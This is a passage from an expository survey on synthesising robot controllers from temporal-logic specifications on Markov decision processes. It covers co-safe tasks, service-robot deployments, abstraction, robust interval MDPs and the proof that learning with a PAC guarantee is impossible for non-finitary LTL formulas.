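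All 70 runs took place in the same maze with the same wall layout, so they support a model of that maze only. If someone moves a wall, some transitions disappear and new ones become possible. If the floor becomes slippery, the probabilities change. The computed policy is still optimal for the old model, but its guarantee no longer applies to the robot. Synthesis also cannot make up for poor hardware. The best possible policy for the stricter requirement fails more than three times in four, and only more reliable controllers or an easier route would change that.

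### Tasks that end

Service robots mostly run errands. These tasks end, so a part of LTL called co-safe LTL is enough to specify them. A formula is co-safe if every run that satisfies it has a finite beginning that guarantees success, whatever happens afterwards. "Reach the site", F site, is co-safe. "Never enter the pit", G ¬pit, is not, because the robot could always enter it later. An endless patrol is not co-safe either. A formula is certain to be co-safe if it uses only the temporal operators X, U and F and applies "not" only to atomic propositions. Such formulas can still express a limited kind of safety. For example, ¬pit U dock requires the robot to stay out of the pit until it reaches the dock.

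Restricting the task to co-safe formulas simplifies the algorithm. A co-safe formula has a deterministic finite automaton, which accepts as soon as it enters a final state, so the algorithm doesn't need Rabin pairs or have to find end components. The policy only has to reach a product state whose automaton part is final. Because the task finishes at a definite moment, the algorithm can also look for the policy that finishes soonest.

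### Service robots in working buildings

In *Optimal and Dynamic Planning for Markov Decision Processes with Co-Safe LTL Specifications* (2014), Lacerda, Parker and Hawes used this approach for a robot in a public area of a university building in Birmingham. The MDP's states were the nodes of a navigation map, and its actions were moves between nodes. A move could end at the wrong node, for instance because of an obstacle. From node 13, "go to node 11" succeeded with probability 0.85 and otherwise left the robot at node 12 (0.1) or node 14 (0.05).

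The robot could also accept new tasks while working. The planner combined the existing product MDP with an automaton for the new task, starting from the current state, and computed a new policy. This preserved progress on the old tasks and removed completed tasks from the model.

The later framework of Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues, described in *Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots* (2019), replaces fixed probabilities with estimates from the robot's own logs. The robot records whether each attempt to travel between two nodes succeeded and how long it took. A separate statistical model uses these records to make predictions for a given time of day, and the planner builds an MDP from the predictions for the time of the task. In an illustrative example, a robot passing the staff kitchen gets stuck with probability 0.1 in the morning and 0.4 at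 lunchtime. The planner treats the probabilities as constant during the task, so a robot that sets out just before lunch may be relying on outdated ones.

The largest site was an innovation centre in Milton Keynes with an area of more than 2,000 square metres. Its map had 94 nodes and four doors where the robot had to wait for someone to let it through. In one task, the robot had to collect an object from a sender and deliver it, or bring it back if the recipient did not take it. It then had to move away to avoid standing awkwardly beside the person. The MDP had 10,976 states and the product had 16,672. Building the model, computing the policy with PRISM and converting it into a form the robot could execute took less than seven seconds in total, which was fast enough to plan each delivery on request.

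Robots using this model worked for more than eight months in total, at sites that included offices and a care home in Vienna. This shows that the software can run for long periods among people, but not how accurate its predictions were, because the paper reports neither the number of journeys behind the estimates nor the share of deliveries that succeeded. The only satisfaction probability it works out in full is for a simulated office, where the robot has to visit three rooms whose doors are each open with probability 0.9, giving 0.9³ = 0.729. Testing the predictions in a real building would require collecting many tasks with a predicted success rate of, say, 0.9 and counting how many the robot completed.

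The deployments showed that what a robot does after a failure matters in practice, and the classical algorithm leaves this open. A robot that has to visit three rooms and finds the first door closed should still visit the other two. Lacerda and colleagues therefore rank three goals. The policy first maximises the probability of completing the task, then maximises the expected progress towards completion, and finally minimises the expected time. A lower goal only decides between actions that are equally good for the higher ones.

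They measure progress on the automaton. Moving from automaton state q to q′ has a difficulty of

log₂(number of possible labels ÷ number of labels that cause the move),

where a label is the set of atomic propositions that hold at one step. If half of the possible labels cause the move, the difficulty is 1, and if only a quarter do, it is 2. The distance from q to acceptance is the smallest total difficulty of any path to the final state, and the robot earns a reward whenever it reduces this distance for good. With this rule, the simulated robot goes on from a closed door to the next nearest room. The ranking also makes it cautious. The direct route has a 0.2 chance of leading it past a fire exit that the task forbids, so it takes a slower one.

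### Cutting a continuous system into cells

Corridors and map nodes can serve directly as states, but a vehicle described by position, heading and speed has infinitely many states, so the engineer must first build a finite model, a step called abstraction. The usual method is to divide the range of possible values into cells and treat each cell as one state of an MDP. Each action runs a particular controller, and its transition probabilities are the chances of ending up in each of the other cells. *A Probabilistic Approach for Control of a Stochastic System from LTL Specifications* (Lahijanian, Andersson and Belta, 2009) applies this method to a system with linear dynamics and random noise, using cells with flat sides and a finite collection of controllers.

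All points in a cell must have the same labels, so no cell can lie partly in the kitchen and partly in the hall. The division into cells can also change the meaning of a formula. Tumova and colleagues describe a task in which the office robot must enter the meeting room right after each kitchen visit, written G(kitchen → X room). If "next" means the next change of label, the robot can cross the kitchen and then go to the meeting room. If the kitchen consists of 50 cells and "next" means the next cell, the robot violates the formula as soon as it moves from one kitchen cell to another.

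Abstraction also makes the probabilities inaccurate, because the outcome of an action depends on where in the cell the system starts. Suppose a robot advances exactly half a metre per step along a line of one-metre cells. If it is equally likely to start anywhere in its cell, it leaves the cell on the first step with probability ½. An MDP that uses this probability for every step predicts that the robot is still in the cell after two steps with probability ¼, but the robot has always left by then. The cell alone is not a true state, and neither was the region alone in the example of the robot among the foam walls.

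Smaller cells reduce the error. Another remedy is to give each transition a lower and an upper bound on its probability instead of a single value, as in *Asymptotically Optimal Stochastic Motion Planning with Temporal Goals* (Luna, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2015). In either case, a guarantee about the original system can require a lot of computation. *Control of Noisy Differential-Drive Vehicles from Time-Bounded Temporal Logic Specifications* (2012) attributes its running time of about 2.2 hours to the need for such a guarantee, and the probabilities computed on its MDP still differed from those in simulations of the vehicle.

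### How fast the models grow

Cutting each variable into 100 intervals gives 100 cells for one variable, 10,000 for two and a million for three. Three variables are enough to describe a car's position on a plane and its heading. An object that moves freely in space needs six, three for position and three for orientation, which gives a trillion cells (100⁶). Combining these cells with a 17-state automaton gives a product with up to 17 million states for the car and 17 trillion for the freely moving object. Halving the width of the cells for a more accurate model multiplies their number by 8 in three dimensions and by 64 in six.

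Models without continuous variables grow in the same way. In the simulated office of Lacerda and colleagues, each door's status is unknown, open or closed, so every additional door can triple the number of states. Six doors give 729 combinations and ten give 59,049, before counting the robot's position.

PRISM and similar programs can handle the smaller of these models. In the 2019 experiments, Lacerda and colleagues also used PRISM for a rival method, which lets the robot ignore parts of a task for a penalty. The rival method's model had 17 million states and transitions in total with four rooms to visit, and with five, PRISM ran out of memory while building the model on a computer with 16 gigabytes. Newer programs and larger computers will have raised this limit, but a model with a trillion states is far larger. Storing a single eight-byte number for each state would take eight terabytes,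 500 times the memory of that computer, and the transition probabilities would need more. Programs can save memory by storing repeated structure only once, which helps if the model is regular enough. Tumova and colleagues still name scalability as a key concern in their 2026 tutorial. Neural policies avoid the table of states altogether.

### Computing probabilities only where the robot goes

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *Temporal Logic Motion Control using Actor-Critic Methods*, tried to avoid building the full table of transition probabilities. Their method requires in advance only a list of the possible transitions, which is enough to find the accepting end components, as it is in the classical algorithm. The method then follows simulated runs and gets probabilities from an accurate simulator only for the states and actions that occur in those runs.

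The policy has just two adjustable numbers, θ₁ and θ₂. Each state gets a safety score, which is the share of nearby states from which success is still possible, and a progress score, which is the smallest number of steps to an accepting component. Both come from the graph of possible transitions. The policy considers every sequence of two actions and gives it the weight

exp(θ₁ · safety of the states it can lead to + θ₂ · change in their distance from the goal).

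It picks a sequence with probability proportional to this weight, carries out the first action, and starts again. With a positive θ₁ and a negative θ₂, the robot prefers safe states and moves that bring it closer.

Training maximises the satisfaction probability by minimising an expected penalty. Whenever success becomes impossible, the robot receives a penalty of 1 and returns to the start. A policy that succeeds with probability p fails (1 − p)/p times on average before its first success, so the policy with the lowest expected penalty also has the highest satisfaction probability. The algorithm's critic uses the sampled steps to estimate how the expected penalty depends on the two numbers, and its actor adjusts the numbers to lower it.

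Ding and colleagues tested the method on a simulated version of the foam-walled environment, enlarged to 164 corridors and 84 intersections. The robot had to gather data and upload it, avoid unsafe regions until it had done so, and enter a risky region only if it later reached valuable data. The MDP had 608 states and the automaton 17, so their product had 10,336. The exact solution by linear programming satisfied the formula with probability 0.92. After 1,100 training steps, the actor-critic policy reached 0.75, so it failed about three times as often as the best policy. The paper proves only that the method finds a local optimum among policies of the two-parameter form, which can be far from the best policy overall. The researchers calculated the policy's success probability exactly, which required the transition probabilities that the method is meant to do without.

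The reported saving is also doubtful. Ding and colleagues say that training required at most 1,100 transition distributions, one per step, against about 30,000 for the exact solution. The larger figure seems to come from counting three controllers in each of the 10,336 product states. But the automaton adds no randomness, so each controller's distribution in a robot state is the same for all 17 copies of that state. Half of the 608 robot states are in corridors, which have one available controller, and half are in intersections, which have at most three. The exact solution therefore needs no more than 304 + 3 · 304 = 1,216 distributions.

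The method could have saved many more simulated trials. The researchers ran 1,000 trials to estimate each distribution, but the algorithm uses the distribution only to draw the robot's next state, which a single trial would have supplied. Training would then have taken about 1,100 trials, compared with up to 1.2 million for the exact solution, without estimating any transition probabilities.

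## When the probabilities are known only within bounds

Each probability in the model of the foam-walled environment comes from 500 trials and has a margin of error of about 0.06. The classical algorithm treats these estimates as exact. *Robust Control of Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Wolff, Topcu and Murray, 2011; conference paper 2012) instead allows the transition probabilities to lie anywhere in a given set. Its algorithm looks for the policy with the highest worst-case probability of satisfying the specification, an approach called robust synthesis. If the set contains the true probabilities, the controller's real chance of success is at least as high as the computed one.

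### Interval MDPs and robust value iteration

The simplest uncertainty set has a separate interval for each transition. An interval MDP replaces each transition probability of an ordinary MDP with a lower and an upper bound. For a state s and action a, the set 𝒫(s, a) contains every distribution over next states that satisfies these bounds.

Suppose the probabilities at the entry of the example building each have a margin of 0.05.

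| Action at the entry | Dock | Still at the entry | Pit |
|---|---|---|---|
| rough | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0 | 0.15 to 0.25 |
| careful | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.25 to 0.35 | 0.05 to 0.15 |

Robust value iteration adds a minimum to the ordinary update:

xₙ₊₁(s) = maxₐ min { Σₜ P(t) · xₙ(t) : P in 𝒫(s, a) }.

For each action, it finds the distribution in the set that gives the lowest value, then takes the action whose lowest value is highest.

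The set usually contains infinitely many distributions, but for intervals a simple procedure finds the worst one. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey by Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), describes it as spending a budget. The procedure sorts the possible next states from lowest to highest current value and assigns each its lower bound. The budget is the probability still needed to reach a total of one. The procedure adds it to the first state until that state reaches its upper bound, then to the second, and so on until nothing is left. This gives the minimum expected value because moving probability from a better state to a worse one can never raise it.

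For the careful action, the order from lowest value to highest is pit (0), entry (x), dock (1). The lower bounds add up to 0.85, which leaves 0.15 to distribute. The pit gets 0.10 of it and reaches its upper bound of 0.15. The entry gets the other 0.05 and ends at 0.30, and the dock stays at 0.55. The worst-case value of careful is therefore 0.55 + 0.3x, against 0.75 for rough. Starting from x = 0, the iteration produces 0.75, 0.775, 0.7825 and so on, and approaches 0.55/0.7, or about 0.786. Careful is still the better action, but it now guarantees 0.786 instead of 0.857.

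A robust policy can also differ from the one that is best under the estimated probabilities. If the margin were 0.01 for rough and 0.08 for careful, the worst-case values would be 0.79 and about 0.743, so the algorithm would choose rough. More trials of careful might reverse that choice.

To handle LTL, Wolff and colleagues first combine the MDP with an automaton, as in the classical algorithm. The automaton adds no randomness, so the bounds carry over to the product unchanged. They then convert the product into a stochastic shortest path problem, in which a controller tries to reach a final state at the lowest expected cost. The standard theory of such problems does not allow a controller to loop forever at no cost, as it could with the earlier action "wait", so the conversion has to deal with such loops. Robust dynamic programming then finds a policy within ε of the best worst-case value,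 and takes O(log 1/ε) times as long as the non-robust computation. Each extra decimal place of accuracy adds a fixed amount to this factor. Wolff and colleagues applied the method to a finite abstraction of a dynamical system and ran the resulting policy on the original system.

### How pessimistic the worst case is

The update chooses the worst distribution separately for each state and action, which assumes that errors in different places are independent. On a real robot, these errors are often related. If the floor is more slippery than the engineer thought, every action on it becomes less reliable, so some combinations of probabilities that the intervals allow cannot occur. Suilen and colleagues call this assumption rectangularity. It is cautious, since ignoring a connection can only enlarge the set of allowed probabilities, and it keeps the computation manageable. For discounted rewards,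 they report that even evaluating a given policy is NP-hard when constraints link the probabilities in different states.

The worst case also depends on whether the probabilities can change during a run. Under static uncertainty they are fixed but unknown, while under dynamic uncertainty they can take new values within their bounds at every step. Both assumptions give the same result for reaching a target in an interval MDP, but their results can differ when a policy needs memory. In the product for the earlier sampling task, the hall occurs twice, so the same floor may have two different slip probabilities in the worst case.

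Lecture slides from the verification program PRISM show how this can change the choice of policy. A system has to reach a goal in exactly two steps. Action a leaves the system where it is with probability p and takes it to the goal with probability 1 − p, so using it twice succeeds with probability p(1 − p). If p is between 0.4 and 0.6, the worst case is 0.4 · 0.6 = 0.24 when p is fixed, but 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.16 when p can change between the steps. Another policy succeeds with probability 0.2, so an algorithm that assumes dynamic uncertainty selects it, even though action a is better if p is fixed. The computed value is still a valid lower bound.

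If only a few versions of the environment are possible, the engineer can list them as separate MDPs. For instance, a lift may be either working or out of order for the whole run. The controller can then find out during the run which version it is in, which the interval model does not represent. However, this problem is harder to solve. Optimal policies may need memory and randomisation, and Suilen and colleagues cite a proof that, for an arbitrary number of versions, deciding whether some policy reaches a target with probability 1 in all of them is PSPACE-complete.

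### Small errors in a task that never ends

A margin of 0.05 at the entry lowers the guarantee by about 0.07, but a much smaller error at the dock can reduce the maximum satisfaction probability from 0.857 to 0. The detour is safe in the model, but suppose each attempt actually carries a 0.001 chance of falling into the pit. The search for accepting end components must then delete the detour along with the direct route, which leaves no accepting component.

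The robot survives 1,000 attempts with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and 5,000 attempts with probability below 0.01. As with the patrol in the four-state world, the maximum probability drops to 0 as soon as the risk is above zero, so no margin of error, however small, guarantees that the computed answer is roughly right.

Tiny chances of success accumulate in the same way. In another example from the PRISM slides, a system reaches its goal with probability ε at each step and otherwise stays where it is. It eventually reaches the goal with probability 1 if ε is positive, but never does if ε is zero.

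Robust synthesis is sound here but may not be informative. If the engineer knows only that the detour's risk lies between 0 and 0.002 per attempt, every policy has a worst-case satisfaction probability of 0, because in that worst case the robot either keeps patrolling and eventually falls or stops patrolling and violates the requirement. The algorithm therefore cannot rank the detour above the direct route. Yet at a risk of 0.002, a robot that takes the detour completes 250 rounds on average before it falls, compared with nine on the direct route. Computing the best case as well does not help, because its value from the dock is 1, so the satisfaction probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

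### Knowing which transitions are possible

Robust synthesis avoids these jumps if the engineer knows which transitions are possible. Every interval must then either exclude zero or contain only zero. Suilen and colleagues call this graph preservation, because all models in the set share the same graph of possible transitions. The accepting end components depend only on this graph, so errors in the transition probabilities affect only the probability of reaching them, which changes continuously.

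The condition rules out an interval such as 0 to 0.002, which leaves open whether a robot on the detour can fall at all. If the engineer knows that it can, and sets the risk to between 0.0001 and 0.002, the model meets the condition but the algorithm still correctly returns 0 for the patrol. If a solid wall separates the detour from the pit, the engineer can set the risk to exactly 0, and the guarantee from the entry is again 0.786.

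Small errors can still have large effects when the probabilities are small. In the earlier slow version of careful, each attempt led to the dock with probability 0.0006 and to the pit with probability 0.0001. If the pit probability is really 0.0002, careful succeeds with probability 0.75 instead of 0.857, and rough becomes the better action. The estimates must therefore be accurate relative to the smallest transition probabilities, not just in absolute terms.

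Experiments alone cannot show that a transition is impossible. One fall proves that the detour is dangerous, but 3,000 safe detours show only that the risk is below about 0.001, with 95 per cent confidence. When the margin of error around an estimate extends down to zero, the method in the PRISM slides replaces the lower bound with a small positive number. This assumes that the transition is possible, which is justified if the engineer already knows that it is.

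Dividing a continuous system into cells often violates the condition. The earlier robot, for example, advances exactly half a metre per step along a line of one-metre cells. It stays in its cell if it starts the step in the first half and leaves if it starts in the second, so the probability interval for each outcome runs from 0 to 1. In the model's worst case the robot stays in the cell forever, although the real robot always leaves within two steps.

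Dutreix, Huh and Coogan (2020), in *Abstraction-based Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Omega-Regular Objectives*, avoid the condition by searching for components that remain winning for all probabilities within the bounds. They then maximise the worst-case probability of reaching one. If the result is too pessimistic, their algorithm divides selected cells. For the robot on the line, half-metre cells would remove all uncertainty, because every step would take it exactly one cell forward. Dutreix and colleagues do not prove that this refinement always converges, but they report that such methods work well in practice.

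### Exact worst-case values

Wolff and colleagues assume a fixed transition graph and approximate the worst-case value. Two later papers do not assume a fixed graph. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs*, give an algorithm that decides whether some policy satisfies a requirement with probability 1 under every member of the set. The algorithm uses only the answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the controller can ensure a non-zero chance of entering a given set of states at the next step, and never the size of a probability. They tested it on models with up to thousands of states.

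*Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to compute the exact worst-case value. It allows any set of transition probabilities that linear inequalities can describe, including intervals and limits on the total error of a distribution. Instead of a DRA, it uses a deterministic parity automaton, which gives each state a number and accepts a run if the largest number occurring infinitely often is even.

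The algorithm starts with any memoryless policy on the product and computes its worst-case value by linear programming. It switches to another action at a state if that action has a higher worst-case value there. With this test alone, the algorithm can stop too early. Suppose the dock also has the action "wait", the detour is perfectly safe, and the current policy waits forever. The dock and the site then both have value 0, so switching to the detour gives no immediate gain. When no switch helps, the algorithm uses the 2025 method to look for a group of states with equal value in which a different policy would satisfy the requirement with probability 1 as long as the run stays there. In the example, it finds the patrol.

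The algorithm always ends with an optimal policy, although the number of updates might grow exponentially with the number of states. A polynomial-time algorithm would also solve turn-based stochastic parity games in polynomial time, which was a long-standing open problem when the paper appeared in August 2026. The classical problem, with exact probabilities, can be solved in polynomial time once the product is built.

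Asadi and colleagues compared their algorithm with a conversion to a game in which an opponent picks one of the corner points of the uncertainty set. The number of corners grows quickly with the number of outcomes an action can have. Within a 120-second limit, the new algorithm solved warehouse models with up to about 1,200 states, while the conversion timed out at a few hundred. On a grid with at most three outcomes per move, the conversion was about ten times faster and handled more than 10,000 states.

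Even the exact answer is 0 for a detour whose risk is between 0 and 0.002. The experiments avoid the most extreme form of this problem because each action has a fixed list of possible outcomes. If the engineer required only that every probability be within 0.001 of its estimate, the set would include models in which every action carries a 0.001 risk of the pit, wherever the robot is. Any endless task that forbids the pit would then have a worst-case value of 0.

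### Replacing "forever" with a number

Engineers can avoid the jump by requiring only a finite number of rounds. Suppose the robot has to complete 20, starting at the dock. Even if each attempt at the detour carries a risk of 0.002, and still reaches the site with probability 0.5, the robot succeeds with probability (0.5/0.502)²⁰, or about 0.92. On the direct route the probability is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, so robust synthesis now ranks the detour first.

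A limit on the number of steps gives a general bound on the effect of model errors. Suppose the outcomes of two models differ at each step with probability at most ε. Their runs then differ over k steps with probability at most kε, so a policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two models differ by at most kε. For ε = 0.001, this bound is 0.1 over 100 steps, but over 1,000 steps it is 1 and therefore uninformative.

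The guarantee ends when the horizon does, and a policy that is optimal for a deadline can take more risks as the deadline approaches. If the robot is at the dock and has one step left to make its last visit to the site, it should take the direct route, which succeeds with probability 0.9, because the detour succeeds only about half the time. This raises its chance of falling from at most 0.002 to 0.1, but the specification places no value on the robot still working afterwards. The policy may also need to depend on the time left, which can multiply the size of its table by the number of steps. Someone also has to choose the horizon, since LTL provides no basis for choosing between a patrol of 20 rounds and one of 20,000, and any finite horizon gives a weaker guarantee than an engineer who wanted the robot to work indefinitely was looking for.

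### Uncertain and unknown environments

Robust synthesis is for uncertain environments whose probabilities can be bounded before the computation begins. The bounds may come from a manufacturer's tolerances, the geometry of a cell, or a building plan that shows no way from the detour into the pit. If the bounds are correct, the guarantee holds for every environment within them, with no added chance of failure from unlucky samples.

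Sometimes an engineer can list the possible outcomes but has no basis for assigning probabilities to all of them. *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) addresses this case with MDPs in which an action can lead to a set of states with a known probability, but how that probability divides among the states is unspecified.

In an unknown environment, the algorithm has to learn from samples. In *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints*, Fu and Topcu start without the transition probabilities and aim for a PAC guarantee. Bounds estimated from samples have some probability of being wrong. As long as the robot has never fallen on the detour, the bounds on its risk of falling there include both zero and a small positive value.

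## A proof that no learner can guarantee success in every environment

No number of samples fixed in advance will settle whether the detour is safe. Yang, Littman and Carbin generalise this difficulty in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*. They prove that any LTL formula can have a PAC guarantee that holds in every environment only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run satisfies the formula. "Reach the site within 20 steps" meets this condition, but "reach the site" and "never enter the pit" do not.

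### Three classes of formula

The theorem depends on what the beginning of a run can settle.

| Class | Defining property | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Every run that satisfies the formula has a finite beginning that ensures success | F site |
| Safety | Every run that violates the formula has a finite beginning that ensures failure | G ¬pit |
| Finitary | For some fixed H, the first H steps of any run decide the matter | ¬pit ∧ X ¬pit ∧ X X ¬pit |

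Guarantee formulas are the co-safe formulas that specify service robots' errands. The recurrence requirement GF dock belongs to none of the three classes, because no finite prefix of a run can confirm it or rule it out.

A formula is finitary exactly when it is both a guarantee and a safety formula. If it is both, the outcome of every run is decided after finitely many steps. If this could take arbitrarily long, there would be undecided beginnings of every length. Because each step has only finitely many possible labels, there would then be an infinite run that is never decided, which is a contradiction. So there is a single H such that every run is decided within H steps.

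Whether a formula is finitary depends on its meaning, not on its operators. For example, F site ∨ G ¬site contains both "eventually" and "always", but it is finitary because every run satisfies it.

### Two environments that look the same

The proof uses two small MDPs with the same three states: a start, a goal and a trap. The robot cannot leave the goal or the trap. It has two actions in the start state.

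| Action at the start | First MDP | Second MDP |
|---|---|---|
| left | goal with probability p, otherwise still at the start | trap with probability p, otherwise still at the start |
| right | trap with probability p, otherwise still at the start | goal with probability p, otherwise still at the start |

The requirement is F goal. The robot should always go left in the first MDP and always go right in the second. In each case it reaches the goal with probability 1, however small p is, because it can keep trying. Unlike in the patrol example, the maximum satisfaction probability therefore doesn't jump. The learner only has to find out which action is correct.

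Suppose the learner takes N samples. Each sample from the start state leaves the robot there with probability 1 − p, in both MDPs and for both actions. With probability at least (1 − p)ᴺ, the learner sees nothing else and has no information about which MDP it is in.

The learner then has to return some policy, and no policy is good in both MDPs. At every step the robot leaves the start with probability p, whatever it does, so only the action it takes on the step when it leaves matters. That action leads to the goal in one MDP and to the trap in the other. The policy's success probabilities in the two MDPs therefore add up to 1, and for any tolerance ε below ½ they cannot both be at least 1 − ε.

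Without an informative sample, the learner behaves in the same way in both MDPs. Its chance of returning a good policy is therefore at most ½ in at least one of them. In that MDP, its total chance of failure is at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ. A PAC guarantee requires this to be no more than δ, so

(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ 2δ.

Taking logarithms and dividing by log(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the bound:

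N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.05, the learner needs at least 22 samples if p = 0.1, about 2,300 if p = 0.001 and about 2.3 million if p = 0.000001. When p is small, the bound is close to 2.3/p. Increasing confidence by halving δ adds only about 0.7/p samples.

A PAC learner must fix its number of samples in advance, using only ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions. Suppose it uses one million samples for this problem. If p is 0.00000001, it has a 99 per cent chance of seeing no informative sample, and in one of the two MDPs almost half of all training sessions end with a bad policy. Any other number fails in the same way for a small enough p. The argument therefore rules out every sample size that depends only on these four quantities, even one that grows faster than any polynomial.

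A learner that knows which transitions are possible still faces this problem, although that knowledge was enough to prevent the jumps in robust synthesis. Suppose that in the first MDP, left leads to the goal with probability 2p and to the trap with probability p, and right does the reverse. The second MDP swaps the two actions, so both MDPs have the same graph. The better action still succeeds with probability 2/3 and the worse one with probability 1/3, and a learner again needs on the order of 1/p samples to tell the two MDPs apart.

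### From one formula to all the others

To extend the bound beyond F goal, Yang and colleagues look for infinite sequences of labels on which no finite number of steps settles whether the formula holds. For GF dock, a run that is at the dock at every step satisfies the formula, but after any number of steps the robot could leave and never return, which would violate it. Yang and colleagues call such a sequence an uncommittable accepting word. In general, it consists of a finite opening followed by a pattern that repeats forever, and there must be a single continuation that makes the formula false after any number of repetitions. An uncommittable rejecting word has the same form but violates the formula, and there must be a single continuation that makes the formula true after any number of repetitions. For F site, an endless stay in the hall can be such a word, since a visit to the site at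 any time would satisfy the formula.

Every formula outside the guarantee class has an uncommittable accepting word, and every formula outside the safety class has an uncommittable rejecting word. A non-finitary formula is outside at least one of these classes, so it has an uncommittable word.

The proof then puts these labels on the two MDPs. For GF dock, the start and the goal both get the label "dock", and the trap gets no label. A run that reaches the goal stays at the dock forever, and a run that ends in the trap never returns to the dock. The robot leaves the start with probability 1, so every policy satisfies GF dock with the same probability as F goal, and the same bound applies. If the repeating pattern is longer than one step, a chain of states replaces each single state. For an uncommittable rejecting word, the goal gets the continuation that makes the formula true, and the trap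 repeats the pattern.

The theorem therefore means that, for every formula outside the finitary class, a learner with a fixed number of samples fails in some environments. A given building may not resemble those environments, but a learner with no information about the building's transition probabilities cannot rule out that it does.

### Why a deadline restores learnability

Suppose the requirement is to reach the goal within 100 steps. If p = 0.000001, the best policy succeeds with probability about 0.0001, so every policy is within a tolerance of 0.1 of the best and the learner can return any of them. If p = 0.01, the best policy succeeds with probability 0.63 and the choice of action matters, but an informative sample turns up once in 100 tries on average. An event too rare to appear in a sufficiently large sample is also too rare to have much effect within a fixed number of steps. Without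 the deadline, the same rare event determines whether the run succeeds.

The proof for finitary formulas uses a product MDP that pays a reward when a run satisfies the formula. The first H steps decide this, so the learner can use an existing PAC algorithm for rewards over a fixed horizon. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, the number of training runs that such problems require in the worst case grows as

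(number of states) · (number of actions) · H³ / ε²,

apart from logarithmic factors. No transition probability appears in this expression. Its dependence on H still makes it costly to replace "forever" with a very distant deadline, because the bound grows a thousandfold when H grows tenfold. The states are those of the product, so a formula that needs more memory also raises the number.

### Which learners the theorem covers

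The argument assumes only that the policy depends on the samples, and perhaps on the learner's own random choices. The same bound therefore applies to learned-model and model-free methods. It would also apply to a neural network or a program with unlimited computing power, because the data lacks the information the learner needs.

The bound holds even when the learner has a generative model, which lets it sample from any state. In the two MDPs, only the initial state is worth sampling, so this freedom gives no advantage. Ordinary reinforcement learning lacks this freedom, so it is at least as hard. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same reasoning to extend a different lower bound from generative models to weaker forms of access. That bound comes from problems with very many states or a long horizon and is not an obstacle when the number of states and the horizon are both small,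 whereas the LTL bound applies with just three states and two actions.

The theorem does not rule out asymptotic guarantees. A learner that samples the start state forever will see an informative transition with probability 1. If it is given that the environment is one of the two MDPs, it can choose correctly from that point on, and could even stop training. But the average wait is 1/p, so nobody can say beforehand how long training will take. Palasamudram and colleagues start from the theorem and aim for optimality in the limit instead.

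### How existing algorithms fared

Yang and colleagues also ran published learning algorithms on the first of these problems, to see whether the number of samples the algorithms need depends on the transition probabilities. The algorithms, from Sadigh, Hahn and Bozkurt and their respective colleagues, all turn an LTL formula into rewards. The requirement was to reach the goal. They tested five values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and 21 sample sizes from 10 to 100,000. For each combination, they repeated the training until they could estimate the chance of obtaining a near-optimal policy (ε = 0.1) with a standard deviation of at most 0.01.

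They report detailed results for one version of Bozkurt's method, which uses Q-learning. For every value of p, the chance of learning a near-optimal policy rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples grew, but smaller values of p required more samples. The results were similar for the other algorithms and for a second test, adapted from a case study by Sadigh and colleagues, in which p ranged from 0.9 to 0.6 and training took between 3,540 and 150,000 samples.

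The paper misleadingly describes the number of samples needed for a 0.9 chance of success as growing "exponentially" as p falls. The five values of p are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, each about a third of the one before, so a number of samples that grows only as a power of 1/p increases by a constant factor at each step and can look exponential. The proved lower bound grows in proportion to 1/p. For a 0.9 chance, it rises about a hundredfold, from 16 samples at p = 0.1 to 1,609 at p = 0.001. Exponential growth in 1/p would soon require more samples than any experiment could collect, but the Q-learning version succeeded at p = 0.001 within 100,000 samples, at most about 60 times the theoretical minimum.

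On a very small problem, the experiment shows how large the gap is between these algorithms and the bound. It cannot show that better algorithms would fail too, but the proof makes that unnecessary. A user who doesn't know p also cannot tell from the number of samples alone how far training has progressed.

### Discounted rewards can favour the wrong policy

More data would eventually solve the problem in the two MDPs. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that a learner can also fail with unlimited data if it pursues the wrong objective. Most reinforcement learning maximises a discounted sum of rewards, in which a reward received after i steps is multiplied by γⁱ, for some discount factor γ below 1. An engineer would like to translate a formula into rewards and a discount factor so that every policy with the highest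 expected discounted sum also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula. The translation may use the states, actions and labels, but not the transition probabilities, which are unknown. Alur and colleagues showed that no such translation exists, even for formulas that only require reaching a target.

A robot can take a quick route or a slow one to a target. The quick route reaches the target in one step with probability 0.99 and otherwise leaves the robot stuck. The slow route leads to a waiting room, from which the robot reaches the target with probability 0.0001 at each step. The slow route is better because it eventually succeeds with probability 1. But if reaching the target earns a reward of 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the quick route is worth 0.99 and the slow one only about 0.01. Raising γ to 0.9999999 increases the slow route's value to 0.999, so the routes are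 ranked correctly. However, if the chance of leaving the waiting room at each step is only 0.0000001, the slow route's value falls to 0.5 and the ranking is wrong again.

More sophisticated rewards do not help, even if they depend on the entire history of the run. If the quick route always works and the robot can never leave the waiting room, a correct reward scheme must give the quick route a strictly higher value, whatever the discount factor γ. Because of discounting, rewards after some number of steps t are too small to close this gap. Now suppose that the quick route very rarely fails and that the robot can leave the waiting room, but with a probability so low that it will almost certainly still be there after t steps. The two routes' values barely change, so the quick route's is still higher, but the slow route now has the higher satisfaction probability. Alur and colleagues note that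 a small change adapts the argument to safety requirements.

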